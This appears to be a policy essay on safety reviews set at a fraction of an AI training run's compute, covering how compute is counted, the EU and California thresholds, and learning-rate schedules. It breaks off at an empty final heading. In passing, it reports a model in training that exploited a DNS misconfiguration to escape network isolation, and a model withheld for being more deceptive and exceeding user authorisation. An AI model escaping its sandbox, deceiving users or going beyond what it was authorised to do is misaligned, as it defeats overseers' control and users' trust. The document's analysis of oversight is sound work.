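# Safety reviews tied to the progress of an AI training run when its total compute is not known in advance

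## How training runs work and how their compute is counted

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The model's output is noise at first, but by the end of the run it can write, translate or program. A safety rule can require action by a certain point in the run, such as a review of the model before a quarter of the run is over. Progress is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the developer uses to train the model. The progress fraction is the compute used so far divided by the total compute of the run, so it is 0.25 at the quarter mark.

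### What happens during a run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which are a very large set of numbers. Pretraining is the first stage and has usually been the largest. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each next token. A training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Together these operations make up one step, which a run repeats tens of thousands of times or more, each time on another batch of text.

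In the later reinforcement-learning stage, the model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, and a program or a second model scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike pretraining, which mostly uses existing text, this stage requires the model to generate its own training material, which also takes compute.

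Developers often put other stages between these two. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical sequence for a small open model: pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. In ordinary usage, "the run" can mean the first of these stages or all six. A rule that uses fractions of a run therefore needs a run boundary, a statement of which computation belongs to the run and when the run starts and ends.

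Throughout a training run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. These let the developer resume after a hardware failure, test the partly trained model, or take training in a new direction from an earlier point. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an example of the last use. Researchers pretrained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens in 95,368 steps, saving a checkpoint every 5,000 to 10,000 steps, or roughly every 5 to 10% of the run. They then took checkpoints from different points and finished training each one separately, with 5 billion more tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning on mathematics, and reinforcement learning.

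One pretraining run therefore had several possible end points. A checkpoint from around step 25,000 would be about a quarter of the way through the long run, but about 91% of the way through pretraining in its own branch, where only 5 billion tokens of pretraining remained.

A run can also branch from another developer's model. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that a team at Thomson Reuters built on Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights were already openly available. The final training run for the larger version took three weeks on a cluster with at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips available. Those three weeks are the whole run if counting starts with the new developer's work, but a late part of a much longer run if it starts with Qwen's pretraining.

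### Counting from the model

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week.

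There are two usual ways to arrive at it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both. The first starts from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes about 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds about 4 more. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) sets out the same accounting.

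Take a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters in use for each token (400 billion) and 4 × 10^13 training tokens (40 trillion). Its pretraining costs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about 10^26. The figures are invented, but they put the model at the scale that the laws discussed below are concerned with. For comparison, the European Commission (2025) works through a real language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than a thousand times less.

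The formula counts only the parameters in use for each token because in a common design, the mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the model. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion of them per token, so the formula gives about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for its pretraining. Counting all 16 billion would give 6.8 × 10^23, nearly six times as much. The Commission offers the simple formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

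The formula also leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *ScAn-Bench* uses a longer formula that includes this computation. The omission is small for ordinary pretraining of a large model. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU, still lists complex architectures among the difficulties of counting compute and identifies a need for standard methods.

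Counting the compute for reinforcement learning requires a second term, for the attempts the model generates. Generating an attempt takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, because the model only makes predictions, while training on it takes the full 6. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts compute this way and adds up both amounts over all the rounds of training. Suppose that the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10^13 tokens of attempts and that its developer trains it on half of them. Generation uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training uses 1.2 × 10^25, for a total of 2 × 10^25, about a fifth of the compute used for pretraining.

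The number of training updates cannot replace this sum. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that two runs in its experiments can have the same number of reinforcement-learning updates but different total compute. The paper plots its results against all training compute and again with the shared pretraining compute subtracted. Both plots are correct, but a run that has used little of its compute by the second measure may have used most of it by the first, which includes pretraining.

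### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, U the utilisation (the average share of that peak the chips achieve) and L the length of time in seconds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

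The first method requires the size of the model and the number of tokens, which the developer knows and may wish to keep secret. The second requires facts about a data centre, some of which a cloud provider or an inspector could learn without seeing the model. Either method works for a finished run, a run in progress, or a future run, provided it has been planned.

None of this gives an exact number. The Commission lets developers use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. That margin is tolerable for judging whether a run has crossed a compute threshold, but rather loose for judging what fraction of the run is complete. If the reported total is 10^26 FLOP, the true quarter mark could lie between 1.75 × 10^25 and 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

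### What belongs in the count

Before calculating a training run's compute, someone has to decide which computation counts as training. For models near its upper threshold, the European Commission generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the resulting data is publicly accessible. By the same reasoning, compute used for failed attempts in a reinforcement-learning stage would count. The total also includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that the developer builds into the model.

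The compute count excludes safety tests and other evaluations, experiments that only informed the staff, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the model's attempts.

Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only pretraining compute. They wrote that the research linking compute to performance dealt with pretraining, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring the compute each time would be impractical. They also thought the difference was small: fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. This last argument holds only if the later stages continue to use little compute compared with pretraining. In the invented example above, reinforcement learning alone uses 21% as much compute as pretraining, and a developer could use more.

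Legislators have in any case gone the other way, in Europe and in California.

### Why the law uses compute, and how much is too much

Regulators would like to know how dangerous a model will be, but they cannot test it before it exists. By the time it does, the developer has spent the money and the weights can be stolen. A developer can estimate training compute beforehand from the size of the model and the amount of data it plans to use. Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add that compute costs little to count, that outsiders can check the count to some extent, and that a threshold mostly spares small developers because compute is expensive.

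They still call compute an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute every year, and improvements made after pretraining can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. A fixed threshold therefore catches some models weaker than intended and misses some stronger ones. They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of the models themselves should decide what happens next. That seems right for thresholds. It also suggests caution about using fractions of compute, since a quarter of the compute need not produce a quarter of the ability.

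Two such thresholds are now in force:

| Where | Threshold | What follows from passing it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", and duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | The model is a "frontier model"; duties on transparency and incident reporting apply to its developer, with stricter ones above $500 million in annual revenue |

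This summer's amendments left the EU threshold unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 and applies it to the cumulative amount of computation. The Commission can change the number. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

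California's figure comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. Under the bill's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the figure includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute and the revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes it as stricter than California's law on the speed of incident reports and the detail of safety frameworks, but otherwise much the same.

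Both thresholds are based on how much compute goes into a model, not on how far a training run has progressed. Both can apply before the total is known. California's definition of a developer covers one that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute, and the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A rough estimate is enough for this. A developer that is unsure whether a run will use 6 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP still knows that it will use more than 10^25, but can't tell whether the run will be a quarter complete at 1.5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

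A compute threshold can also be applied without defining where a run ends, whereas a fraction of the run's total compute depends on both its first and last operations. In the Commission's reading, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and everything the same developer does to it afterwards, even after release, belongs to the same model. The compute count therefore keeps rising and may eventually cross the threshold.

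Suppose a rule requires a review before 25% of the run, and the run is that of the 400-billion-parameter model. A quarter of 9.6 × 10^25 is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer's logs would show the day the run reached that count. That day is the right one only if pretraining stops at 40 trillion tokens and no later training counts as part of the run. Including the reinforcement-learning stage moves the quarter mark to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and doubling the length of pretraining moves it to 4.8 × 10^25 even without reinforcement learning. The developer may not have decided either matter when the run reaches 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would know how much compute it had used but not what the total would be.

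## What an obligation at a fraction of a run requires, and why one might want it

With C for the compute used so far and T for the run's total, the progress fraction is f = C / T. A rule can make a duty fall due when f reaches a set value, and that moment is the review point. A simple clause of this type, which will serve as the model from here on, might read:

*A developer shall carry out no more than 25% of a training run before the model passes a safety review.*

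As arithmetic, C may not exceed 0.25 × T until the model passes.

### What the clause presupposes

The clause works only if the developer and the regulator agree on what counts as part of the run and how to measure C, the compute used so far. They also need an estimate of T, the run's total compute, and an error in T moves the review point by the same proportion. If the review is due at 25% of the run, a developer that estimates T at half its true value will stop at 12.5%. One that estimates T at twice its true value will stop at 50%, and one that estimates it at four times its true value will not reach the review point until the run ends.

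Somebody also has to carry out the review, preferably somebody who did not train the model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection* similarly bars people at companies that store spent nuclear fuel from inspecting their own work.

Reviewers need enough staff as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out the evaluations. The model clause sets no deadline for the reviewer, so if the reviewer were short of staff, training would stop until the review was finished. That is safer, but it gives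 developers a good reason to lobby for a deadline.

Reviewers may also need compute. One idea is to give them a fixed share of the run's compute budget for tests at several points during training. For the hypothetical 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP pretraining run in the previous section, one per cent would be 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. But the allowance depends on the run's total compute, T, so while T is uncertain, reviewers do not know how many tests they can run.

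Finally, training past the review point must have a consequence. *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes two kinds of power that ONR can use to stop work on a nuclear site. "Primary powers" come from the site's licence conditions, and an operator that disobeys them commits an offence. "Derived powers" come from arrangements the operator itself has made, and have no basis in statute. If an operator ignores a decision made under a derived power, ONR considers using a primary one. An AI company's promise to pause a run for review resembles a derived power with no primary power to back it up, unless some law makes the promise binding.

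### To report, to test or to hold

A review point can carry duties of very different weight, the lightest of which is a duty to report. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at various times, including, as appropriate, "before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies tell the public, or at least trusted bodies such as their home governments, when they expect a run to begin and end, how much compute they expect it to use, and how they will monitor the model during training. Testers could then plan their work, and officials could check the figures against one another, since a run's length, compute and data should be roughly consistent.

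Belfield expects this to be little burden on companies, assuming they already have the information. That is probably right for dates and locations, but companies may not know a run's total compute in advance. A report at the quarter mark would therefore be most useful if it gave an updated estimate of the total, T, alongside the compute used so far.

A duty to test goes further but still lets training continue, because testers work on a saved checkpoint. OpenAI has begun something similar voluntarily. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that on 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose access can include saved checkpoints. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's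 largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research, another of the four, will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The weakness of testing without pausing training is that the developer has trained the model further by the time the results arrive. Suppose a run takes 100 days at a steady speed, so each day completes 1% of it. If testers receive the checkpoint from day 25 and need two weeks, they deliver their results when the run is 39% complete.

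A duty to hold removes that gap, because training stops until the model passes. Builders have long distinguished the two arrangements. *Hold and Witness Points*, from the Australian construction company Hutchies, defines a witness point as one where an inspector may inspect the work, but the work may proceed. At a hold point, nobody may continue without authorisation. The *Standard Specification for Roadworks* (2024), from the Department of Infrastructure, Planning and Logistics in Australia's Northern Territory, contains schedules of both. Hold points have legal force in nuclear regulation. A standard British licence condition allows ONR to forbid an operator to move from one stage of construction to the next without its consent, and to order a halt.

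The model clause creates a hold point at 25%, but a developer can avoid stopping by starting the review early. In a 100-day run with two weeks of tests, the developer could hand over the checkpoint from day 11 and keep training, stopping only if the model had not passed by day 25. A longer review is harder to fit in before the hold point. ONR typically advises operators to allow three months for a permission. A reactor project lasting years can absorb that wait, but it would nearly double the length of a 100-day training run.

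Nuclear regulators also place hold points differently. A safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives as examples the first pouring of concrete, the installation of major safety equipment and the arrival of fuel on site. It recommends choosing moments when inspectors can still observe or test the work, especially before irreversible steps, and telling the operator about them as early as possible. None of its examples is a percentage of the work. Pretraining has few such events, since one step is much like the next, so a fraction of the run is an obvious way to mark a point in it.

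### Proposals and laws so far

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommended that developers first test weaker models, from earlier runs or preparatory experiments, to forecast what the planned run would produce. Researchers could then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. If the results were worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause training, and under a mature system of regulation an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky run. The intervals could be set in days or training steps as easily as in fractions of the run's total compute.

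No law or bill appears to set a duty at a percentage of a training run. The European and Californian laws start from absolute amounts of compute. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the US government has asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, so the timing depends on the release date. Anthropic (2026) proposes US legislation that would cover models with dangerous enough capabilities and use revenue and spending thresholds to identify the largest developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the rules would apply above 10^25 FLOP.

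Anthropic's chief executive returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines five principles for legislation, including risk assessment, testing and limits on the pace of development. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The essay also calls for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

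Company practice has moved towards reviews between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a review before a model advances, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A regulator or company can apply all of these rules without knowing a run's total compute, which is probably part of their appeal.

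### How well the case for a mid-run review holds up

The argument for the model clause is roughly that dangerous abilities can appear before training ends, that a developer can stop more cheaply and safely while most of the run is still ahead, and that a review point set as a fraction of the run scales with the run's size.

There is now direct evidence of danger during training. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model still in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to get past its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Shevlane and colleagues had already warned that models develop abilities their developers do not foresee, and Belfield also expects surprises during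 training.

The incident is weaker support for a review at 25%, because it involved a model that could act on a computer. During ordinary pretraining a model only predicts text, so the more immediate danger is that someone steals the weights. In the invented example, pretraining uses 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning another 2 × 10^25. A model that first receives tools when reinforcement learning begins would get them about 83% of the way through the run, long after a review at 25%.

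Continuous monitoring suits this danger better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system can run without a value for T, though it adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers.

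Stopping a run early is cheaper than stopping it late only if the developer never resumes it. A pause costs about the same whenever it comes. If the chips stand idle for 14 days of a 100-day run, the developer loses machine time worth 14% of the run and the release slips by two weeks, whether the pause comes at the quarter mark or the three-quarter mark. Anthropic warned prospective investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That delay came before pretraining began, when f was zero and Anthropic had no partly trained model to abandon.

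Giving up on a run is another matter, since an early decision saves all the compute still to come. Suppose that a review during training would catch a fatal flaw that the developer would otherwise discover only at the end. If p is the chance of such a finding, a 14-day hold pays for itself when p × (1 − f) is at least 0.14:

| Progress at the hold | Compute saved by giving up, as a share of the run | Chance of a fatal finding needed to repay the hold |
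|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 16% |
| 25% | 75% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 25% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | the hold never pays |

These figures assume that the chips sit idle during the hold, but Shevlane and colleagues point out that well-run developers can fill the gap with other useful work. If that recovers four-fifths of the lost value, the necessary chance at the quarter mark falls from 19% to about 4%. Testing a copy while training continues avoids the idle time, and wastes two weeks of training only if the testers find the flaw. A developer that cared only about money would therefore test without holding, so the case for a hold has to be based on safety.

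An early review does have advantages here, because the model is weaker and the developer has more ways to respond. ONR sometimes controls construction that poses no immediate nuclear hazard, to prevent the "foreclosure of options" that might have made the finished plant safer. Shevlane and colleagues list comparable options for AI: study the cause of the problem, change the data or training method, or train a smaller model. Training is easier to undo than construction, though. A developer that finds a flaw at 90% of the run can return to a checkpoint from 25% and repeat the 65% in between, but it cannot take back stolen weights. It may also find stopping harder once it has spent most of the money. For much the same reason, Shevlane and colleagues advise against firm promises to investors or customers about release dates.

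A fraction does adjust to the size of the run in the burden it puts on developers. At 25%, a developer can still save three-quarters of the compute, whether the run is large or small. The danger does not scale in the same way. If a second run uses 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much as the first, its quarter mark falls at 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the compute of the entire first run. If the first run produced a dangerous model, the second, trained with the same methods, might reach similar abilities at around 10% and continue to 25% before anyone had to review it.

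### Why the clause needs an earliest moment too

A review at 25% examines an unfinished model, so a pass is weak evidence about the final one. The unfinished model has had a quarter of the compute, and usually none of the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or use tools. According to ONR's guidance, when a regulator looks at plans too early, operators can wrongly assume that it has accepted a draft. An AI developer could likewise present a pass at 25% as approval of the finished model.

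The review may also reveal little that is new. If the developer's previous model used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the new run will use 9.6 × 10^25, the checkpoint at the quarter mark has used as much compute as a model that testers could have studied for months. Leaving aside better data and algorithms, testers will see a more capable model than the last one only if the new run uses more than four times as much compute.

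At this point, reviewers can compare the developer's forecasts with the results so far. A model well ahead of its forecast would be a reason for caution about the remaining 75% of the run. Reviewers can also inspect the security and monitoring that the stronger model will need, much as the IAEA uses hold points to check that a builder is ready for the next stage.

To see more of what the model might become, reviewers could ask the developer to finish a branch from the checkpoint, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where each branch took extra pretraining equal to only 2.5% of the long run. The finished branch would better show what the early weights can do, but it still wouldn't show what three times as much further training would add.

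All this depends on the checkpoint being late enough to be worth testing. The model clause sets only a latest moment, so a developer could comply by submitting the model on the first day, when its output is still close to noise. A better version would be:

*The review shall examine a saved checkpoint from no earlier than 15% of the run, and the developer shall not train beyond 25% before the model passes.*

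In a 100-day run, this gives reviewers ten days before training has to stop. It also makes the clause much more sensitive to uncertainty about T. Let L be the lowest plausible total and H the highest. To be sure of complying whatever the total turns out to be, the developer must submit a checkpoint trained with at least 0.15 × H of compute and stop training by the time it has used 0.25 × L. It can do both only if H is no more than about 1.67 times L.

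Suppose a developer expects to use between 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The checkpoint must come no earlier than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but training must stop at 1.5 × 10^25, so no checkpoint qualifies. Lowering the earliest moment to 7.5% of the upper estimate would make both limits 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would then have to stop training as soon as it saved the checkpoint, and if the run went on to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, reviewers would have examined a model with 92.5% of its training still to come.

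## Why the total is often unknown until the run ends

A developer that can only estimate its total as between 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, like the one in the last example, may be unsure for two separate reasons. It may not have decided how long to train, or nobody may have settled which computation counts as part of the run. Better planning helps only with the first reason, since people could still dispute what counts even if the developer had logged every operation.

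### Learning rates and the length of pretraining

The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the parameters. A high rate speeds up training, but it also makes the parameters keep overshooting instead of settling, so developers lower the rate towards the end. The plan for raising and lowering it is called the learning-rate schedule, and some schedules require developers to know the total number of steps before training starts.

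The cosine schedule was the standard for years. The rate climbs to its peak during a short warm-up, then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to 10% of the peak at the last step. Leaving out the warm-up, the rate at step n of a run of N steps is

rate = peak × [0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πn/N))]

At step 25,000 of a 100,000-step run, this schedule sets the learning rate to 87% of its peak. In a 200,000-step run, the rate at the same step is 97% of the peak. The training program therefore needs the total number of steps, N, from the start, and anyone who can read its settings can see the planned length.

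A wrong guess about a run's length worsens the model's performance. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, trained a model of 36 million parameters with cosine schedules of different lengths and compared the loss, the average prediction error, at four stopping points. The schedule that ended at the stopping point had the lowest loss each time. Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, explain that continuing past the end of a schedule is also difficult, because the final learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss jump, after which training recovers slowly.

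The alternative, which Hu and colleagues named warmup-stable-decay, holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase. When the developer wants a finished model, it copies a saved checkpoint and trains the copy while the rate falls to zero, which makes the loss drop sharply. The developer can then continue training from the original checkpoint at the full rate.

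In small experiments, this flexibility does not seem to produce worse models. Hu and colleagues found that a decay over 10% of the training tokens was enough, but 2.5% was not. Hägele and colleagues matched the best cosine schedule almost perfectly with a 20% decay on a model of 210 million parameters, and nearly matched it with a 5% decay in a run of 200,000 steps. They also trained a model of a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which averaged 46.26 on a set of benchmarks with the cosine schedule and 46.20 or 46.23 with a decay, depending on the shape of the decay. Their test at 8 billion parameters used only 12 billion tokens.

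In *IMU-1* (2026), a report on small models, a 20% decay again matched cosine, at a loss of 3.125. A 10% decay gave 3.234, which is worse even than the 3.188 from no decay, so the 10% result may be partly noise.

If the decay takes a share d of the run and begins when the developer has used S of compute, the total is

T = S / (1 − d)

With a 10% decay, the developer can wait to choose T until the run is 90% complete. For the invented 400-billion-parameter model, that point comes 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP into pretraining, while a review at 25% is due at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

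*WSM* (2025) proposes dropping the decay too and merging saved checkpoints instead, which would remove the last technical sign that a run is ending. Hägele and colleagues averaged weights over a stretch of training and got better models at every point, though not quite as good as those produced by a proper decay.

Developers also have reasons to put the choice off. The loss is fairly flat during the constant phase, which makes the final performance hard to forecast, as *Through the River* (2025) points out. Longer training can also save compute later, when the model is used. Hu and colleagues estimated that their 36-million-parameter model could match a 170-million-parameter one with about four times the training compute, and that each use of the smaller model would take about a fifth as much compute. A developer that expects more customers than it did at the start may reasonably decide to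 train for longer.

### Large models with an open end

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that mainstream large-scale projects have recently adopted the constant-then-decay schedule, and that the constant phase often lasts weeks or months.

In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) say they avoided the cosine schedule for their family of openly documented Japanese models partly because the "final token budget may change". They trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate and periodically split off a branch in which the rate decayed. The branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. The team then switched to an improved text collection for another 4.2 trillion tokens and added about 1.2 trillion more in a mid-training stage.

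Pretraining could have ended with any of the three branches. A review set for a quarter of the way through would have fallen at about 0.5 trillion tokens if the total had been 2.1 trillion, as in the shortest branch. With the eventual total of 11.7 trillion, it would have fallen at 2.9 trillion, which is more than the shortest branch's entire total. An inspector could not have learned the total from the program's settings either, because the number of steps entered for the constant phase was only an upper bound.

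This run used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain on 10.5 trillion tokens, only roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold. Many developers of leading models do not publish their full training process, so there is only indirect evidence that the very largest runs are equally open-ended.

### Crashes, early stops and extra data

Hardware failures can also push a run past its planned total, because after each one the developer has to repeat every step since the last checkpoint. If the developer saves a checkpoint after every 1% of the run, and ten crashes each lose half that interval on average, the repeated steps add 5% to the compute.

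Redoing part of a run can increase its total compute. Suppose a developer finds a fault in the data at 40% of the planned compute and returns to the checkpoint from 30%. If the discarded steps count, the total rises to 110% of the plan and the progress fraction falls from 40% to about 36%. A run that has just passed its review point can then fall below it again, so a rule has to specify whether discarded steps count.

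Stopping early has the opposite effect, so a review comes later in the run than intended. With the constant learning rate schedule, a developer can try a decay, look at the result and decide that the model is good enough. If it planned 10^26 FLOP and stops at 6 × 10^25, a review held at a quarter of the planned compute took place 42% of the way through the actual run, even though nobody did anything wrong.

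Continued pretraining extends a run that seemed finished. The developer takes a checkpoint from before the learning rate decay, adds data and resumes training, perhaps months later.

### Reinforcement learning has no natural end

Pretraining uses up text. The LLM-jp team chose to change its data after about 6 trillion tokens because by then the model had seen the main Japanese collections roughly once. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes new attempts at the same tasks, so the developer can go through the tasks many times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which more compute meant more passes through a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Its training recipe permanently drops problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time, since these teach it little. A developer that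 runs short of problems can add harder ones.

What eventually stops the stage is a judgement that further gains are not worth the money or the delay. Khatri and colleagues asked whether developers can predict those gains. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of unseen problems that the model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches but never reaches. C is the compute used in this stage, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

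In the largest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Such predictions give a developer a sound basis for a compute budget.

It does not give the developer a total. The curve keeps rising, ever more slowly, and the developer still has to choose a point on it. With B = 2, close to a value that Khatri and colleagues measured for their own recipe, the choice looks like this:

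| Share of the possible gain at which the developer stops | Compute for the stage | Quarter mark of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 × M | 0.5 × M |
| 90% | 3 × M | 0.75 × M |
| 95% | 4.4 × M | 1.1 × M |
| 99% | 9.9 × M | 2.5 × M |

Two developers with identical curves could differ fivefold in their totals, depending on how much the last few points matter to them.

The prediction also comes late, because the successful fits used the first third to half of the compute. At the quarter mark, the developer would have had less data to fit. The formula also assumes that the model and data stay fixed, and changes to the training recipe can move the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A developer that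 makes such a change halfway through a run has a reason to train for longer than it planned.

This mattered less when the reinforcement learning stage was small. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. If reinforcement learning adds 3.75% to the hypothetical pretraining run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the quarter mark of the whole run is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it adds ten times as much, or 37.5%, the quarter mark is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

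Training can resume after it seems to have ended, as may happen with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 the company dropped the model's planned release because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement-learning runs and to build future GPT-6 models from it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as routine.

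The training run may have ended when OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may still be going. Suppose, with invented figures again, that pretraining took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the rejected reinforcement-learning stage took 2 × 10^25. A new stage of 4 × 10^25 then starts from the base model. The new model inherits nothing from the rejected stage, so its total is 1.36 × 10^26 FLOP. Its quarter mark is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which was passed long ago, during pretraining. A rule that treats each reinforcement-learning stage as a separate run would put the review 10^25 FLOP into the new stage, when it could still influence the training.

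### Which computation belongs to the run

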